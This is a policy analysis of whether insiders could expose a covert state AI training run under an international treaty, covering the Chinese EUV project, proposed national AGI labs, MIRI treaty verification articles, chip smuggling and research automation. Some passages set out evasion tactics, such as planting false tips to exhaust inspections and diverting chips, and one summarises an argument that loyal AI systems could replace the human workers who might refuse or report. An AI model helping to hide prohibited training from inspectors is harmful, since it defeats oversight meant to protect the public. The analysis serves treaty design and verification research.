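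A 2026 dispute shows how little governments may reveal, even to their allies' citizens. According to Hindustan Times' *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it’s concerned China may have top chip*, the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML's leaders that one of the company's EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied this, saying the machines are as big as a school bus and need constant upkeep by its staff. Other American officials said they had evidence that ASML had exported EUV-related equipment to China, which the company denied. The officials refused to show the evidence, citing the sensitivity of the information and its sources.

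The Dutch parliament then asked whether Washington had shared any proof. Sjoerdsma, the new trade minister, replied in *Beantwoording vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21)* (2026) that he would not discuss contacts with other countries in public, but that there was currently no reason for enforcement action. A government that received an insider's report about a covert AI project could face the same problem. It might believe the report but be unable to convince anyone else without endangering the insider.

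### How good a test the lithography project is

The press first reported the secret project most of a year after the engineers had finished the prototype. Nobody outside the governments concerned knows whether another government found out earlier, which is what would matter for a treaty.

Any disclosure rate calculated from the lithography project depends on guesses about how many people understood it and for how long. Suppose the secret work lasted five years. If 200 people understood it, one public exposure in 1,000 person-years gives a yearly rate of one in a thousand per person. At that rate, an AI project of 300 people would have a 45 per cent chance of exposure within two years. If 3,000 people understood the lithography project, that chance falls to about 4 per cent. Both figures may be too high, since the project is known only because somebody talked.

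The leak's timing is more informative than the rate. When the story appeared, the machine was at least two years from making chips, so foreign governments still had time to respond, for example by restricting sales of parts. A large training run may take only three months, and the model is ready to use soon afterwards. A leak that came early enough to matter for lithography would come too late for a treaty meant to prevent the training itself.

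China has since become more open about its progress. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* reports that a Chinese company has demonstrated a 15-watt source made mostly from domestic components, though it is still years from being viable. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) describes China as touting a breakthrough. China can gain prestige from a machine it was entitled to build, but a government that had trained a prohibited model could not boast about it without admitting that it had broken a treaty.

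### American proposals for a national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The following April, *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) set out what such a programme would need. Harris and Harris run Gladstone AI, an American firm that works on AI and national security, and interviewed more than 100 specialists for the report. Readers cannot check many of its claims, because most of the people it quotes are anonymous and some passages are blacked out. Harris and Harris also argue strongly for tighter security, which gives them a reason to stress how bad current security is.

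They describe an industry that leaks constantly. In 2020, as independent researchers, they were already hearing about companies' unannounced training runs. They say one expert can pass a valuable technique to another in a ten-minute conversation. This is alarming for anyone trying to keep American technology from China, but it is encouraging for societal verification, because news of a training run can spread among friends and former colleagues without anyone deciding to become a whistleblower.

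The proposed project would try to stop such conversations. Investigators would ask staff about their travel and where their relatives live, and check the answers against other sources. Security officers would monitor communications continuously and could require people to hand over personal phones and laptops. The research would move to new sites far from cities.

Strict vetting would exclude many capable people. A senior researcher at one company told Harris and Harris that well over half of its frontier researchers were born abroad and that a fairly high proportion of its employees were Chinese nationals. Their report proposes expanding a scheme that already gives some foreign staff limited access to American national laboratories.

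People who failed the vetting would still be a problem for a covert project. They might know what their company had been planning and which colleagues had left for the new site. They would also have a grievance and live outside the project's monitoring. Harris and Harris accept that the government must decide what to do with these people, but part of their answer is blacked out.

Vetting also takes time. The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) finds that most American experts on AI security work outside government, and that existing hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring them in fast enough in a national security crisis. A secret laboratory would have the same difficulty, with more people to clear. Harris and Harris suggest replacing the official clearance process with private background checks, which they expect to be quicker and more thorough.

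### What vetting and isolation do to disclosure

A state laboratory can make every step from knowing of the work to being believed harder than a company can.

| Step | What the state can do | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing | Keep teams apart | Researchers training one model need to know about one another's choices |
| Recognising | Tell staff that the work is lawful and defensive, and hire people likely to agree | Staff can read a public treaty |
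| Reporting | Monitor phones, restrict travel, house staff on site and threaten prison | Relatives, rejected recruits and former staff live outside the site |
| Being believed | Keep documents inside and deny that the informant worked there | Purchases, patents and satellite images may support the account |

If a state laboratory halved the chance of success at each of the four steps, the disclosure rate would fall to a sixteenth. For a project of 300 people with an initial rate of one in a thousand per person per year, the chance of exposure within two years would drop from 45 to about 4 per cent. No study seems to have measured how much clearances reduce disclosure, so the true effect could be smaller or larger.

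Selecting for loyalty mainly affects whether people recognise and report a violation. Someone who joins because they believe their country must win a race may think the treaty is a mistake or, like Ken Alibek at Biopreparat, assume that the other side is cheating too. A company that hires for technical skill will probably have a wider range of opinions among its staff.

Vetting still misses people. Theodore Hall worked at Los Alamos, where the Manhattan Project's security was tightest, and Snowden was an NSA contractor. People also change their minds after vetting, as Alibek did once he saw the American sites. Isolation can delay such a change by limiting what staff hear from outside, though it may also make them resent the project.

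The ASML veterans in Shenzhen worked under aliases, so a technician who did not know them could have given a foreign government only false names, which would have made the story harder to check. But the new recruit recognised his old colleagues on sight, because so few people in the world had worked on these machines. Any of the veterans could have identified the others. Frontier AI researchers also tend to know one another, so aliases would hide them from cleaners and guards better than from their peers.

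### Builders and suppliers

A state project would need many people besides researchers. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimate that the United States could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 if it pooled private companies' chips and spent as large a share of its income on the project as it did on the Apollo programme. That run would need about 10,000 times as much computation as GPT-4 did. The project would use chips equivalent to 27 million H100s and draw 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho don't estimate how many staff it would need or say how secret it would be.

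Nobody could build something on that scale unnoticed. Everyone Harris and Harris discussed this with, including people from the intelligence agencies, agreed that the energy use would reveal the project to other countries. Their intelligence sources said that splitting it between distant sites would not solve the problem, because the links between sites would be too easy to attack. Pooling the chips would also affect every company that had expected to use them.

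A much smaller project could still break a treaty. The 30,000 H100 chips in the earlier example, which would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days, would need only about 42 megawatts on Berg and Ho's assumptions about servers and cooling. That is less than 1 per cent of the power for their national project. Engineers would still have to connect the electricity supply, but they could easily believe they were working on an ordinary data centre.

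Suppliers may notice more, and some of them would be in the rival country. Harris and Harris report that American data centres depend on Chinese manufacturers for important components, some of which have no other source. A Chinese manufacturer could therefore notice unusual American orders before any American employee talked. Harris and Harris also expect that foreign customers would wait longer for Chinese generators and transformers if China were quietly building large facilities, though they admit that the customers would probably blame ordinary supply problems.

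The lithography project shows how a state can hide a project from its suppliers. The laboratory took parts from old ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through chains of companies that concealed the final buyer. Someone who sold a used part to an unknown trading company had nothing useful to report. The laboratory also used restricted components from the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this.

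The parts in a machine can still expose a buyer. *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a different Chinese machine, which uses an older form of lithography and contains lenses that the German company Zeiss sells only to ASML. An engineer who saw those lenses would know they had arrived by an irregular route, even without knowing anything about who built the machine. AI chips offer a similar clue if manufacturers record who bought each one.

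### Researchers who leave and researchers who object

A sudden departure of well-known researchers could alert other countries. If a government took staff from several AI companies at once, their colleagues would probably notice within days, and a foreign agency watching a short list of leading specialists might notice soon after. China avoided sudden departures in its lithography project by recruiting over several years, partly among retired people. A government could also recruit slowly for an AI project if it planned far enough ahead, but the work would then start later.

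Some proposals would give people inside the project a protected way to object. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a channel like the one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the American agency that oversees nuclear power plants. There, a three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews a technical disagreement. The employee can appeal, and can stay anonymous by having a surrogate present the case. Technical staff on the AI project could also stop a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to reject new runs.

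Harris and Harris want similar protections despite their emphasis on secrecy. They would require staff to report problems and have overseers speak directly to researchers. A former researcher told them that companies now try to crack down on employees they suspect of talking to the government. In this respect, a state project could leave the government better informed than it is today.

These channels would mostly carry information upwards. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes sending reports of dangerous capabilities to the board, the project's auditors and designated officials in the executive branch. This might work very well if managers had exceeded a treaty limit without permission, but if the president had ordered the violation, the complaint would reach people who already knew about it.

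A complaint could still matter, because it would create new witnesses. The surrogate, the panel and perhaps the board would learn that someone inside considered the work unlawful. A board that Congress had made independent might refuse to approve the run. But an employee given a polite hearing might feel less need to go outside, and the security staff would learn from the complaint that somebody was unhappy.

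Legal protection is also uncertain. Hastings-Woodhouse cites the federal office that handles whistleblower cases, which calls protection for people who use dissent channels "untested". Since 2013, contractors have had their own protections for reporting a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. As under California's law, knowing only that a training run was too large might not be enough to qualify. Hastings-Woodhouse would lower the standard to a reasonable belief that speaking out makes a catastrophe less likely.

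Neither proposal gives foreign inspectors a way to hear from staff. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to develop technology for verifying international agreements, so she has a possible treaty in mind. Harris and Harris are more sceptical, and say that no national security professional they spoke to took cooperation with China or Russia in this area seriously.

### Whether a state already runs a secret frontier laboratory

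None of these works identifies a frontier AI laboratory that a state is running in secret. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses an American project as something that might happen, as do Berg and Ho, and Harris and Harris urge the government to prepare for one. The Shenzhen laboratory builds machines for making chips and does not train models. All three proposals date from 2025, and none was a search for hidden laboratories, so they are weak evidence of what governments were doing by late 2026. The Shenzhen prototype had been working for most of a year before the public heard of it.

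A government might not need a separate laboratory. Harris and Harris cite reports that local officials in China phoned headhunters trying to recruit DeepSeek's staff and told them to stop. Potential investors reportedly had to go through the provincial Communist Party committee first. A state with that much influence could order a prohibited training run inside an existing company. The researchers would keep their jobs and still publish some of their work, so a foreign agency watching for sudden departures would see none.

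## What treaty proposals ask of insiders, and what a covert project could hide

If a prohibited training run takes place inside an existing company, one of its researchers would probably have to report it. Three proposals describe how a treaty could make that easier. Two come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

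Article X of the treaty MIRI proposed alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would give whistleblowers legal protection and a way out of the country. Baker and colleagues want states to agree to regular private meetings between employees and verifiers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, also from MIRI, lists 28 verification methods, including interviews, search warrants and intelligence work on the people most likely to join a covert project.

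| Approach | Step it helps most | What the accused state must do | What still works if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal protection and asylum | Reporting | Exempt reports from its secrecy laws and let informants leave | Asylum for people who get out on their own |
| Private meetings with verifiers | Recognising and reporting | Let verifiers meet its staff, and show staff their employer's declarations | A hotline that staff use at their own risk |
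| Interviews, searches and intelligence | Being believed | Admit interviewers and search teams | Spying, and interviews with people who have left |

### What makes a violation easy to recognise

The way a treaty defines a violation partly determines how many insiders will recognise one. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, which few employees could identify. It would also prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents (H100e) outside a monitored site. One H100e is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and 16 of those chips cost about half a million dollars in 2025. A technician who cannot tell whether a training run is lawful can still count the chips in a hall and ask whether inspectors have ever been there.

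The chip rule also gives insiders longer to act, because an undeclared hall full of chips breaks the treaty for as long as it exists. By contrast, a thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of capacity would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days, and the engineers might then return to lawful work.

In the earlier illustration, one insider in ten recognised the violation, and a project of 300 people had a 45 per cent chance of exposure within two years. If a clear rule raised that share to one in two and nothing else changed, the chance would rise to 95 per cent. A government would try to keep staff from recognising the violation, perhaps by telling them that the hall had a confidential licence. The treaty agency could respond by publishing a list of monitored sites, though states might not want to disclose the military ones.

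*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* suggests two inexpensive measures that would make such a cover story harder to believe. National leaders would announce that taking part in prohibited work is a serious offence even under orders. The CIA's director set a precedent in 1973 by ordering all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. Companies would also have to submit regular statements that no prohibited research was under way, signed by at least five employees from different divisions. According to the paper, these statements would probably be ineffective against a highly competent adversary. They would still give employees a reason to ask questions before signing.

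Much prohibited research would not break the chip rule, however. The same paper cites a finding that about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. A team doing similar work could stay within the 16-chip limit, so inspectors would not catch it by counting chips.

### Protecting the person who reports

Article X covers anyone with material information, including contractors, suppliers and public officials, as well as relatives and close associates who help them or are at risk. They may report violations that are still being planned, and the article voids any confidentiality agreement that would stop them. Parties to the treaty must offer whistleblowers and their families asylum, supply travel documents and help them travel safely. Punishing a whistleblower, or revealing their identity without good reason, would itself break the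 treaty.

This would help an American engineer whose company was cheating, since the engineer can already travel and mainly fears dismissal and lawsuits. It would do less for a Chinese engineer who needs official approval to go abroad, because travel documents from another country do not replace that approval.

The article forbids criminal action in retaliation for a report, but it is also unclear whether whistleblowers who took part in the violation could still be prosecuted for their own prohibited work. A note to another part of the treaty suggests that governments might treat the deliberate development of superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The engineers who know most about a training run would then have the most to fear from admitting they worked on it. Competition authorities deal with a similar problem by granting immunity to the first member of a cartel to confess, and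 a treaty could do the same.

Criminal penalties would probably also make covert projects smaller. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* guesses that they would cut total effort on frontier research to 1 to 10 per cent of its previous level. Anyone who still joined a covert project would have accepted the risk of prison, so they might be less likely to report it than an ordinary employee.

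Baker and colleagues rely more on regular meetings between verifiers and insiders than on individual courage. Verifiers could accept reports without the accused state's agreement, but they could hardly hold these meetings without it. If the state suddenly refused to continue them, that would at least be a warning. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear practice can treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of cheating, and that an AI treaty could define the refusal itself as a violation. However, the meetings would reach only people whose employer has declared them, so they would miss everyone at an undeclared site.

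### From a report to an inspection

Under Article X, a credible report can lead to a challenge inspection, in which the treaty agency demands access to a suspected site. The host state must open the site within 24 hours, and until then officials may watch it and check the people and vehicles leaving. A research team could delete its files in that time, but a state would struggle to remove thousands of chips unnoticed.

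The agency's Executive Council must first approve the inspection by a majority. In the agreement that MIRI describes in its longer report, the council starts with only two members, the United States and China. A majority would require both votes, so either country could block an inspection of its own territory until the council grew. To prevent this, the rule would have to exclude the accused state from the vote or let one member order an inspection alone.

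Governments may also hesitate to request inspections. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand short-notice inspections anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, no member has ever demanded one. An insider could therefore take a serious risk to inform a government that then decides a confrontation is not worthwhile. The paper proposes international search warrants for buildings, files and computers. A judge appointed with the host country's consent might approve them, which would make refusal harder to justify.

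*Article IX* of If Anyone Builds It's proposed treaty would let inspectors interview researchers who used to work on prohibited topics, without waiting for a report. Inspectors could also monitor where these researchers live and work, and place auditors in high-risk organisations. A note to the article cites Luan's guess that fewer than 150 people could be trusted to lead a frontier training run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* counts hundreds to thousands of experts, because it includes people who can design or make advanced chips. Inspectors could repeatedly interview a group of that size, but they would still miss anyone who learned the work after they had listed the experts.

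### How much a covert project could hide in Plan A

*AI 2040*, a scenario by the American nonprofit AI Futures Project, can be used to make numerical estimates about a covert project. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. The scenario recommends Plan A, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, explains how the two countries would do this without trusting each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres the other side could audit.

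The scenario estimates that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation, if it began diverting chips a year before the agreement. The estimate puts an 80 per cent probability on that range and assumes that both the diversion and the American effort to stop it are competent.

One branch of the scenario gives the covert project about 500,000 H100e, or 0.25 per cent of the roughly 200 million in the world at the start of 2029. The full interval runs from 200,000 to 2.8 million on the same total. At 40 per cent of capacity, 500,000 H100e could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in under six days. If the chips were H100s, they would need about 700 megawatts of power on the assumptions used earlier, although newer chips would need less. A government might have to spread them over several sites, each with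 its own builders, technicians and electricity supply.

An engineer's tip without documents would probably not count as "unambiguous evidence", but it could still start an investigation. The estimate also covers only what China could acquire and doesn't account for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

Insiders are less useful at first because no agreement is in force for the first year of the diversion, so the people who move the chips are not breaking one. A warehouse manager who sent 5,000 chips to an unnamed buyer becomes a witness only when the buyer fails to declare them. Inspectors could interview logistics and purchasing staff soon after the agreement took effect, before memories faded and records disappeared.

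The longer a covert project has to run, the more likely it is to be exposed. By the scenario's calculations, as reported by Astral Codex Ten, a covert project with about 1.5 per cent of the world's computing capacity would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, mainly because the legal projects have vastly more chips. The plan therefore lets computing capacity grow but strictly limits new training methods, which, unlike chips, can leak to a covert project.

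Keeping a secret for ten years is much harder than keeping it for two. At an illustrative disclosure rate of one in a thousand per insider per year, 300 insiders have a 95 per cent chance of exposing the project within ten years. If fear cuts the rate to one in ten thousand, the chance falls to 26 per cent, but it returns to 95 per cent if housing the chips at many sites raises the number of insiders to 3,000. Even late exposure would be useful. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reports that the secret nuclear programmes that early inspections missed all came to light or ended before they produced weapons. All this assumes that the covert project needs ten years, and it would need less time if it obtained better methods.

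The scenario rates detection of a project of 500,000 H100e as very likely even with existing methods, but with less confidence than its conclusion for 2040. It predicts that by 2040 both governments will be very confident that no covert project exists, partly because of better lie detectors. It also says that further work could substantially improve its analysis of covert projects.

Today's lie detectors would not support that confidence. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that the CIA and the NSA require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Suppose inspectors tested 5,000 researchers and officials, of whom 300 were working on a covert project, with a test that was right 90 per cent of the time. It would flag 270 participants and 470 innocent people, or 740 in all. With no covert project,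 it would flag 500. Inspectors could not rely on that difference unless they knew the test's accuracy, because a test that was right 85 per cent of the time would flag 750 people with no project at all. They could still use the results to decide whom to question again.

### Chip smuggling as a test

Chip smuggling gives a rough idea of how much hidden computing capacity is discovered. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world's stock. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000, less than half the median estimate.

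The gap depends partly on an assumed detection rate. Epoch AI produced one estimate, with a median of 530,000, by adding up the known allegations and adjusting for undetected smuggling. It assumed a detection rate of about 25 per cent, but considered anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible. This assumption drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, so it is not evidence of how often insiders reveal hidden chips.

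A second estimate is more useful for that purpose because it does not use the detection rate. Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each probably sold, and allowed for chips that bypassed the dealers. The median estimate was 700,000 chips, which suggests that a lot of smuggling stayed hidden. But the plausible range is 230,000 to 2.3 million, and if the true number is near the low end, most of the smuggled chips have already been discovered.

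Two cases account for almost 90 per cent of the alleged total, and neither shows an insider setting out to expose a violation. In one, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, press reports say that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The suspicion in that case came from comparing two sets of records. The allegations remain largely unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

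But many dealers talked to reporters quite freely. *The Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and spoke to 25 of them, and *The New York Times* spoke to 11 sellers. The dealers needed customers, and selling the chips is legal inside China. A secret state project would have no reason to advertise, and its suppliers could go to prison for talking. The share of its supply that became public would therefore probably be smaller than the share of smuggling that did.

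An inspection can also miss what matters. One broker's $120 million order was so large that Nvidia had to send staff to the site to make sure the equipment was properly installed. The order still appears among Epoch AI's cases, which exclude attempts known to have failed.

Buying chips in many separate deals would make it more likely that at least one deal is exposed. Suppose a government collected 500,000 H100e through ten independent purchases, each with a 25 per cent chance of detection. The chance of at least one being detected would be about 94 per cent. But the discovery might reveal only a dealer and a shell company, several buyers removed from the covert project. Epoch AI points out that catching a repeat offender can reveal earlier deals, but by then those chips have usually arrived.

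Dating exposure by when the public learned of it also makes it look later than it was. Supermicro's shipments to the company that allegedly passed the chips on became public with the indictment, but American officials had put a hold on them long before. For the purposes of a treaty, exposure therefore came before the indictment.

The smuggling estimate is mildly discouraging for Plan A. Three per cent of the world's stock is more than double the 1.4 per cent at the top of the scenario's range, although the smugglers faced weaker enforcement than the plan assumes. Because the world's stock grows quickly, 660,000 H100e would be only about a third of 1 per cent of the scenario's total by 2029, but still more than its covert project needs. China could in theory assemble the project from chips smuggled before 2026, if they still worked, but it would have to take them from many companies, whose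 managers would know the chips were gone.

The United States also could not work out how many chips China had hidden by subtracting the declared ones from the country's total. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes the size of that total as an unanswered question. Worldwide, *How to Catch a GPU* traces 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them and expects about a million, or 5 per cent, to remain unaccounted for. Counting alone cannot show whether those chips are broken, in storage or running in a hidden data centre, but someone who has seen them could say.

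### Reports that carry secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because monitoring thorough enough to prove compliance often reveals enough to threaten a state's security. Insiders make this problem worse because an engineer who knows the size of a training run usually also knows how it worked, whereas an IAEA inspector can weigh uranium without learning how to design a bomb. An employer would also see a private meeting it is not allowed to monitor as an ideal place for a foreign intelligence service to recruit a spy.

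MIRI accepts that its agreement could leak sensitive information and would give up the American lead in AI, and considers this better than a race to superintelligence. A government less worried about superintelligence would want to keep the leaks small. Baker and colleagues would limit both interviews and whistleblowers' reports to a narrow set of questions the states had agreed on in advance. Inspectors might ask about undeclared chips, for example, but not about training methods. Under Article X, inspectors may pass on to the Executive Council only what is relevant to the treaty.

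Who conducts the interviews also matters. States may trust interviewers from a third country more than officials from a rival, but an international body would take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence. Baker and colleagues suggest that a national verification office could hire citizens of other countries as interviewers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* mentions a different safeguard, in which the researcher's own country oversees the interview. This would protect secrets, but few people would accuse their government in front of one of its officials. The official could instead approve the questions beforehand and stay out of the room.

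Narrow questions work well for hidden data centres, because inspectors can visit the building and see the chips, but badly for prohibited research. If an engineer says only that a team is working on a banned method, inspectors have to examine the code to check the claim, and the code is what the employer most wants to protect. Inspectors could instead have an AI auditor examine the code and report only whether it broke the rules, then wipe the auditor's memory. Baker and colleagues consider this possible but do not know when such systems will be reliable enough.

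### False and planted reports

Some reports will be wrong. An engineer may mistake a lawful training run for a prohibited one, and asylum or a reward may tempt people to invent a violation, as Curveball did after seeking asylum in Germany. Governments could also plant reports, for example by accusing a rival's military laboratory of hiding chips so that inspectors are sent inside. Article X gives the accused state some protection against this, because the state must approve the inspectors and need not accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

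A cheating government could exploit that limit by planting false tips. Suppose the treaty agency has 100 equally plausible tips about sites in one country, and only one is true. With 20 inspections, it has a 20 per cent chance of choosing the right site. If the government plants another 400 equally plausible tips, the chance falls to 4 per cent. Anonymous channels, which protect genuine whistleblowers, also make this tactic easy.

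The agency would therefore need to rank tips before it used up its inspections. Two reports from people who do not know each other deserve more weight than ten that repeat the same story. A technician could also copy down a few serial numbers from chips in a suspicious hall, so that the manufacturer could check who had bought the chips and whether anyone had declared them. A forger would find it hard to guess the serial numbers of chips that were really missing. The numbers would reveal nothing about how a model was trained, and they would do little to identify the technician, since anyone who worked in the hall could have read them.

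## Automation of AI research and the number of people who need to know

If AI systems replace a project's technicians and engineers, fewer people will be able to copy down serial numbers for inspectors or recognise an unlawful training run. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published unusually detailed figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. Anthropic's staff has nevertheless grown quickly, but this is only partly reassuring, because a company with customers has reasons to hire that a covert project would not have.

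### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic announced on 17 September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the figure is based on a scale devised by Epoch AI, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. "Leads" means AL4, at which Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, more than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or higher, meaning Claude did at least large parts of it under close direction. None of the work reached AL5.

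Anthropic derived the index from Slack messages and other internal records, and its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* notes that the company used its own models as raters. Outsiders therefore have to trust both the records and the models' ratings. Even if the 26 per cent is exactly right, it describes who does the work rather than who knows about it, since every task at AL4 still has a human supervisor.

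OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims a similar advance. By its own measurements, OpenAI had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a code editor.) But over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and very little of the agents' output was high-level planning.

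Newer figures suggest the same. Anthropic stated in its stock market prospectus, filed in late October, that Claude wrote more than 90 per cent of contributions to the company's code in September. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the prospectus doesn't define a contribution, and that Anthropic admits nobody independent has verified several of its operating figures.

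The best outside check comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research and interviewing staff. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to using AI in research. It also found that researchers used the models mainly as assistants rather than replacements, although it saw signs that fully autonomous contributions could soon matter more.

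### Staff numbers at Anthropic

Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Much of this growth was in sales, finance and recruitment, but the technical teams grew too. The technical share of the workforce fell from 61 to 56 per cent over a year because other departments grew faster, according to *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), a Russian news report on an internal study that Anthropic published in October. If the share was still 56 per cent in September, Anthropic had almost 3,000 technical employees, about three times its entire staff at the end of 2024.

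The clearest change is in hiring, where the share of beginners among Anthropic's new technical staff fell from 27 to 9 per cent between January 2025 and June 2026. The company cautions that it adopted agents while growing and reorganising, so the study cannot show that AI caused the fall. If it did, automation is first removing the people who know least about a project. Most of the insiders who exposed the weapons programmes in Israel, Taiwan, Iraq and the Soviet Union held senior posts, so losing beginners would reduce the chance of exposure less than one might expect from the size of the fall. The reduction would be larger in the longer term, because hiring fewer beginners now would leave fewer senior engineers in the 2030s.

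The people who remain may also learn more about the whole project. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that managers at Anthropic doubled the number of code changes they made. The share of interactive AI sessions spent on setting up, directing and supervising agents rose from 10 per cent in autumn 2025 to 22 per cent in spring 2026. Someone who divides a task among several agents needs to understand how the parts fit together, which is the knowledge compartmentalisation is meant to withhold. But in some of Anthropic's teams, reading all the output of these sessions could take more than half the working week, so a supervisor could easily miss evidence of a violation in unread work.

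Automation may also stop colleagues from hearing about each other's work. OpenAI found that researchers posted fewer questions in one of the main channels for getting technical help from other teams. Attendance fell at the office hours that several teams held for researchers with faulty experiments, and one team stopped holding them. When an engineer asks an agent instead of another team why a training run keeps crashing, that team does not learn from the question that the run exists.

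OpenAI's account gives no staff numbers, and comparable evidence from China is missing. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

None of this shows how small a covert team could be. Anthropic's revenue from July to September 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. A company growing that fast needs people to serve customers and start new products. A covert project has no customers and could use the same agents to do a fixed amount of work with as few people as possible, so commercial headcounts could keep rising while the smallest workable team shrinks.

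### What a smaller staff does to the chance of exposure

At a disclosure rate of 0.00116 per insider per year, 300 insiders have a 50 per cent chance of exposing a project within two years, and 30 insiders have about a 7 per cent chance. This comparison assumes the 30 are no better informed than the 300. In the earlier breakdown of this rate, one insider in ten recognised the violation, and each of those 30 people had a yearly chance of about 1.16 per cent of exposing the project. If only people who recognise the violation can expose the project, the chance of exposure depends on how many of them automation removes.

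| Staff | People who recognise the violation | Chance of exposure within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 300, before automation | 30 | 50% |
| 30, with informed and uninformed staff cut equally | 3 | 7% |
| 30, half of them informed | 15 | About 30% |
| 30, all of them informed | 30 | 50% |

A tenfold cut in staff could therefore have almost no effect on the chance of exposure, or reduce it to a seventh of its previous level. The hiring data suggest that the early cuts would fall mainly on people who know little. Once they were gone, further cuts would have to fall on people who know more.

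Faster research also shortens the time in which somebody might talk. If METR's estimate of a 1.9-fold speedup applied to a covert project that would otherwise take two years, the project would finish in just under 13 months. With 300 insiders, the chance of exposure would fall from 50 to 31 per cent. METR considers speedups from 1.3 to 3 plausible, which would put the chance between 41 and 21 per cent. A covert project would probably gain less than Anthropic, since it would have fewer chips for experiments.

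Running agents also takes chips. One in ten OpenAI researchers uses more than $7,000 worth of AI output a day at customer prices. Thirty people using that much 250 days a year would use over $50 million worth annually, enough to buy about 1,700 H100 chips at the 2025 price. The number of chips actually needed would differ, because customer prices include profit and other costs, but even a hundredth of 1,700 would exceed the 16-chip limit in MIRI's proposed treaty.

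The chips needed to run agents matter most for prohibited research, which otherwise needs few. A team that replaced colleagues with agents would become easier to find by its hardware. Instead of building a hidden data centre, it could run the agents in a declared one, disguised as permitted work, but staff and inspectors there could notice.

### Who would be left to refuse or report

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most general argument that automation removes human checks. It argues that even dictators have needed soldiers, civil servants and workers, who could refuse to cooperate, but that advanced AI would let a leader replace them with systems loyal to one person. A small group could then develop new weapons without "any human workers who might whistleblow".

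The argument is about coups, but it also applies to a treaty. A government that wanted to hide a training run would need a few willing leaders and enough computing capacity, and would no longer have to find 300 people willing to break an agreement.

Baker and colleagues expect managers, data centre workers and overseers to remain, but these groups are not equally useful as witnesses. The managers ordered the violation or at least accepted it. The data centre workers may never learn what the chips are computing. The overseers, who check what the agents are doing, are probably the best witnesses because they understand the work and can see it going wrong, but theirs are also the jobs a violator would most like to automate.

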